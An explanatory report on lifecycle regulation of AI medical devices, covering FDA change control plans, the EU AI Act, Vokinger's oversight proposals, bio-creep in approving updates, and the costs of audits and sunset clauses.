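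As of October 2024, the FDA had not approved any device that could update itself, according to Fierce Biotech's *How will regulators adapt to adaptive AI?*, a report from an industry conference in Toronto. It is unclear whether the agency has authorised one since. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI*, a blog post from August 2026, describes a device as self-updating, apparently GE HealthCare's MIM Contour. But its summary says that developers no longer have to restart the approval process, which would also be true of a device that the company retrains under a PCCP.

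### Who checks the updates

An obvious criticism of PCCPs is that makers largely monitor themselves. The company collects the data, runs the tests, decides whether the update has passed and keeps the results in its own files, and the FDA doesn't see those results before the update is released. If the company later submits the device again for another reason, the FDA expects a summary of the earlier updates but does not intend to re-examine whether they were adequate.

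In *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the US approach concentrates risk in the period after a device goes on sale, when drift may go unnoticed. Detecting drift takes good data and technical staff, which some hospitals lack.

The main reply is that the FDA authorises the tests and the pass mark before the company has any results. The company can't switch to an easier test after a disappointing result without a new submission. If the company departs from the plan, its device will generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the agency can seize it or seek a court order. The company must also keep the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA.

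This is a good answer to the worry that companies will change the criteria for success later, but it provides no independent check on whether they ran the tests properly. The exception for failed tests also leaves some room for judgement, since the company itself investigates why an update failed.

The safeguards are weakest for 510(k) clearance, the most common route to market. For a device that needs premarket approval, the FDA must reject a PCCP if the maker's manufacturing methods or controls violate the agency's quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it may withhold clearance over such a violation only if the violation is substantially likely to pose a serious risk to health.

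### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar but much less detailed provision. It treats AI medical devices as high-risk systems, which need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Carvalho and colleagues explain that a change is not substantial if the maker defined it at the first assessment and described how the system would continue to meet the requirements. They object that the Act is unclear about which other changes are substantial, though it directs the European Commission to write guidelines. The EU's medical device rules also apply, and according to Lee and colleagues, they offer only limited scope for authorising changes in advance. A maker could therefore satisfy the AI Act's rule on planned changes and still need a new assessment under the device rules.

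## Vokinger's proposals for oversight after approval

Vokinger, Hwang and Kesselheim set out five proposals in their 2022 chapter, *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*. They want stronger clinical evidence before a device goes on sale. After that, they want a list of changes that need no review, regular audits, an expiry date for each authorisation, and public disclosure of changes. The FDA has since adopted something close to the list and parts of the audit and disclosure proposals, but not the expiry date.

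### Evidence before sale

Ideally, the authors write, makers would run prospective trials of devices that predict, diagnose or treat disease, and would measure outcomes important to patients. Without such trials, patients and doctors lack information they need to make decisions. The authors also think stronger evidence would help companies by building trust. They compare medical AI with self-driving cars, which may be safer on average than human drivers but caused great alarm when one killed a pedestrian. To leave room for innovation, the authors would match the amount of testing to the device's risk.

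The FDA has not raised its demands in this way. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist* explains that clearance confirms a model can perform a technical task under specified conditions. Makers need not show that patients do better. According to HealthDay (2026), *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* linked only 2.5 percent of the devices to registered prospective trials. The search covered a trial registry and a database of publications, so it may have missed some trials, but it would have to have missed a great many for the true share to be much higher.

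In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), Vokinger, Muehlematter and Bluethgen traced the predicates of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. They found that more than a third originated from devices without AI in the first generation. The finding supports the chapter's call for better evidence and shows no change in Vokinger's view.

### A safe harbor for agreed changes

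The second proposal is a safe harbor, a list of agreed changes that need no new review before release. Makers and regulators would draw it up together for the whole industry. Vokinger and her co-authors consider this especially important for adaptive algorithms, which can't adjust in real time if each adjustment has to wait for a regulator's review.

The chapter suggests, for example, that a safe harbor could cover performance changes that involve no new intended use or type of input, provided the maker agrees that they pose no safety risk to patients. The maker would record each change. A change from "aid in diagnosis" to "definitive diagnosis" could fall outside the safe harbor. Doctors would rely on the software more and have less reason to look for its mistakes, even if the software itself were the same.

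A PCCP follows the same principle, but each maker negotiates its own plan with the FDA. An industry-wide list would save that work, though it could hardly set a suitable pass mark for every device. A PCCP also requires stronger proof, because the maker must pass tests that the FDA has authorised, while the chapter's example relies on the maker's assurance.

The FDA's predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can allow more changes to inputs than the chapter's example. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* lists four versions of Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms, that the FDA cleared between November 2018 and June 2021. Two of the updates added another manufacturer's images, and one added three-dimensional mammography. The chapter's example would not cover the three-dimensional images, because they were a new type of input. A PCCP can cover additional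 scanners if the maker describes them in advance.

### How allowed changes add up

Vokinger's concern about accumulated change applies even when every update passes its test. Suppose a device detects 90 percent of patients with a disease, and an update passes if it lowers sensitivity by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. Ten updates that each lose a full point would all pass, but the device would then miss 20 of every 100 patients with the disease instead of 10.

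The second update fails at 88 percent if the allowance is always measured from the original 90 percent, as the margin is in the FDA's intensive care example.

Statisticians call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". The term comes from drug trials in which researchers show that each new drug is not much worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They accepted an update if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than five points and at least one improved. The simulated manufacturer submitted updates that each lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the team compared each update only with the latest approved version, both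 measures ended up significantly worse than at the start.

The same paper shows a weakness in comparing updates only with the original. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and recovered. A rule that used only this comparison did about as badly as approving everything, because an improved device can lose all its gains and still match the original. If the device in the illustration rose from 90 to 95 percent, it could later slip back to 89. Adding a comparison with the latest version, as the FDA recommends, would stop a sudden fall but might not stop a decline of one point at a time.

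Feng and colleagues therefore compare each update with every version approved so far. With a one-point allowance, a device that had reached 95 percent could not fall below 94. They also correct for the number of tests. Without this correction, a maker that submitted ten bad updates, each with an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, would have about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one through. In the simulations, their stricter rules controlled bio-creep without blocking many useful updates. But those rules rely on the patient population staying the same.

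### Approving updates when patients change

If the patient population changes, the original device may no longer be a safe benchmark for updates. For example, if the original now detects only 80 percent of cases, an update that detects 79 percent would pass a test that allows a one-point drop.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, deals with this by letting the software abstain, which in practice could mean referring the patient to a human expert. Abstaining has a fixed cost, so there is a standard that doesn't depend on any version of the model. The method then learns how readily to approve updates:

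1. In each period, the maker proposes an updated model.
2. Several approval strategies run side by side. One approves every update immediately, one requires a statistical test, and one always abstains.
3. Data from the next group of patients, with the correct answers, show how large each strategy's error (its "loss") would have been.
4. The method gives more weight to the strategies that did better. Each new weight is proportional to the old weight × e^(−λ × loss), where λ sets how fast the method learns.

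For example, suppose two strategies have equal weight and losses of 0.1 and 0.3. If λ is 1.6, the average value in Feng's simulations, their weights become about 58 and 42 percent. Feng proved that the method can keep the expected average loss below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a chosen margin, if conditions change by only a limited amount in each period.

The simulations ran for 50 periods with 75 labelled cases in each. The best fixed strategy differed between the four scenarios, but a version of the method that chose among 12 strategies matched or beat the best one in every scenario.

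Feng also used the records of more than 40,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2009 to 2019. A model predicted which patients would die in hospital, and a simulated maker retrained it every quarter. Without updates, the model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. The method kept the average loss at around 0.08. Approving every update blindly did slightly better, at 0.075. Caution can worsen performance when most updates are good, but Feng considers blind approval too risky in practice.

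Privacy protections had blurred the dates in those records, which may have hidden some drift. Feng therefore added a test on Yelp reviews with exact dates. A locked model's average error in predicting star ratings rose from 0.85 to 1.15 over about a decade. Repeated statistical testing worked best on the reviews, and the new method did almost as well.

The method needs more work before a regulator could use it as a rule. It tracks a single measure, so a gain in specificity could hide a loss of sensitivity. It also needs representative patients and a correct answer for each one. Its guarantee covers average performance, so a device could still perform poorly in a given month. Feng also had no approved adaptive devices to test it on.

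### Audits and a sunset

Vokinger and her co-authors suggest two simpler safeguards. The first is a regular, built-in audit that would use data from actual practice to check outcomes chosen at approval. Unlike a test before release, which examines one update, an audit can detect a decline from any cause, including changes in patients or in how doctors use the device. Choosing the outcomes in advance serves the same purpose as fixing the pass mark in a PCCP.

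The other guardrail is a sunset, meaning that an authorisation expires automatically after a set time, such as five years. Regulators could then review the device's performance and all the changes made since approval, and decide whether its benefits still outweigh its risks. This review would complement audits, which might miss problems outside their chosen outcomes or apply outdated medical standards. A sunset also requires the maker to justify keeping the device on sale, so the regulator does not need a reason to reopen an old decision.

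The chapter offers audits and a sunset as possibilities but does not specify who would run the audits, what would follow a failed one, or whether hospitals would have to stop using a device whose authorisation had lapsed.

### Public disclosure

Vokinger and her co-authors propose making a device's functions and modifications public, especially for adaptive software. Manufacturers would report each year on the data they collect, and tell regulators, doctors and patients about changes to algorithms, inputs and performance. The FDA would state in its summaries whether a device uses AI and whether its algorithm is locked or adaptive. European authorities, which publish no comparable summaries, would start publishing them. The authors expect disclosure to build trust and to let companies and regulators learn from products that fail.

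Public summaries of cleared devices have often lacked basic information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Only 47 percent of the summaries gave a sample size, and 4.5 percent gave the demographics of the people studied. These figures predate the final PCCP guidance, which advises makers to tell users about updates.

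### What the FDA has adopted

| Proposal | FDA practice in late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical evidence matched to risk | Trials for most high-risk devices, but no general requirement for 510(k) clearance | Largely absent |
| Safe harbor | PCCPs, which the FDA authorises device by device | Adopted in part |
| Audits against outcomes fixed at approval | Monitoring plans for some devices, with no general duty to audit | Adopted in part |
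| Automatic sunset | No general expiry date | Absent |
| Public disclosure | A public list of AI devices and advice on labels, but incomplete summaries | Adopted in part |

The FDA came closest to a general policy on monitoring in its draft guidance of 7 January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The guidance covers managing AI devices from design to use and the information makers should submit. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the agency warned that performance may degrade in use and advised makers in general to have a monitoring plan.

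The advice is weakest for 510(k) clearance, the most common route to market. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for clearance unless it has already made one a "special control", a requirement for a particular type of device. It may set such a control when it authorises a new type of device through the de novo route, and it may make a plan a condition of premarket approval.

The draft has moved slowly. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the FDA's second-priority list. In April 2026, the agency's device chief, Michelle Tarver, said it still planned to finish the guidance (MedTech Dive, 2026). The guidance was still a draft that October, when the agency made it a top priority for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Even the final version will not be legally binding.

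In autumn 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in use. In *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, Law (2025) reports that the agency wanted practical ways to detect, assess and reduce changes in performance. The FDA noted that makers mostly test devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions.

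### Industry's reply

Device makers answered that existing rules are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, and the endoscope maker Olympus. They point out that quality rules already require every maker to monitor feedback, handle complaints, deal with faulty products and make improvements. They argue that a separate system for AI would duplicate this work. *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two associations had earlier called the draft guidance partly redundant.

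They are right that the FDA could build audits into existing quality systems. But complaints reveal only the failures that somebody notices. In the illustration, the device misses ten more patients in every hundred, and each miss might look like an ordinary error or go undiscovered for months. The American Hospital Association also told the FDA that the agency's harm-reporting form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for risks specific to AI. An audit would check for a decline in performance without waiting for a complaint.

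Some industry comments come closer to Vokinger's position. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and health care providers, supported mandatory studies after sale for high-risk devices and lighter oversight for low-risk ones. A broader duty to monitor might require a new law. In *A Closer Look at FDA's Newly Released AI/ML Action Plan*, Gowda (2021) predicted that industry would resist monitoring and noted that the FDA expected to need new legal powers to go beyond pilot projects.

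### Whether audits and a sunset are worth the cost

The main difficulty in an audit is finding enough patients whose true diagnosis is known. If an audit covers 100 patients with the disease and the device detects 80 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 72 to 88 percent, which is enough to show a fall from 90 percent. Detecting a fall of one percentage point would take about 3,800 patients with the disease.

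At the rate of cancers found in the London breast-screening trial, an audit would need about 12,700 women to include 100 cancers, and nearly half a million to include 3,800. A maker that supplies many hospitals could manage the smaller audit, although some missed cancers would be found only later. Audits are therefore a practical way to catch decline that accumulates over several updates, even where nobody could reliably measure the loss from one.

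A five-year sunset would be slower. If the device in the illustration lost one point every six months, it would reach 80 percent just as its authorisation expired. Renewing the AI devices now on the FDA's list every five years would also be a heavy workload, with more than 300 renewals a year, nearly twice the number of AI devices the agency authorised in 2024. MedTech Dive reports that staff cuts in 2025 affected the FDA's experts in AI and digital health, although the agency later reinstated some employees.

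Companies would bear costs too. The law firm ArentFox Schiff argues in *Beyond the Algorithm* that lifecycle regulation favours large companies by making it harder for new ones to enter the market. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It says that rules can be too strict or too lax, so its concern is more with how they are designed than with oversight itself.

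A sunset would also need firm enforcement. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* describes drugs that regulators approved early on the condition that companies finish their trials later. Many of those trials were never completed or failed to confirm a benefit. The review suggests that regulators could be stricter with AI in radiology, where feedback on performance can arrive quickly.

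The case for audits is stronger, because they can find a decline sooner and take less of the regulator's time. A sunset would be easier to justify if it applied only to devices that change under a PCCP or learn in use. If the share of devices with a PCCP across the whole list matched the one in six that Almarie's team found for 2024, about 54 a year would come up for renewal. Locked devices without a PCCP would be exempt from the sunset but would still need audits, because drift can affect them too.
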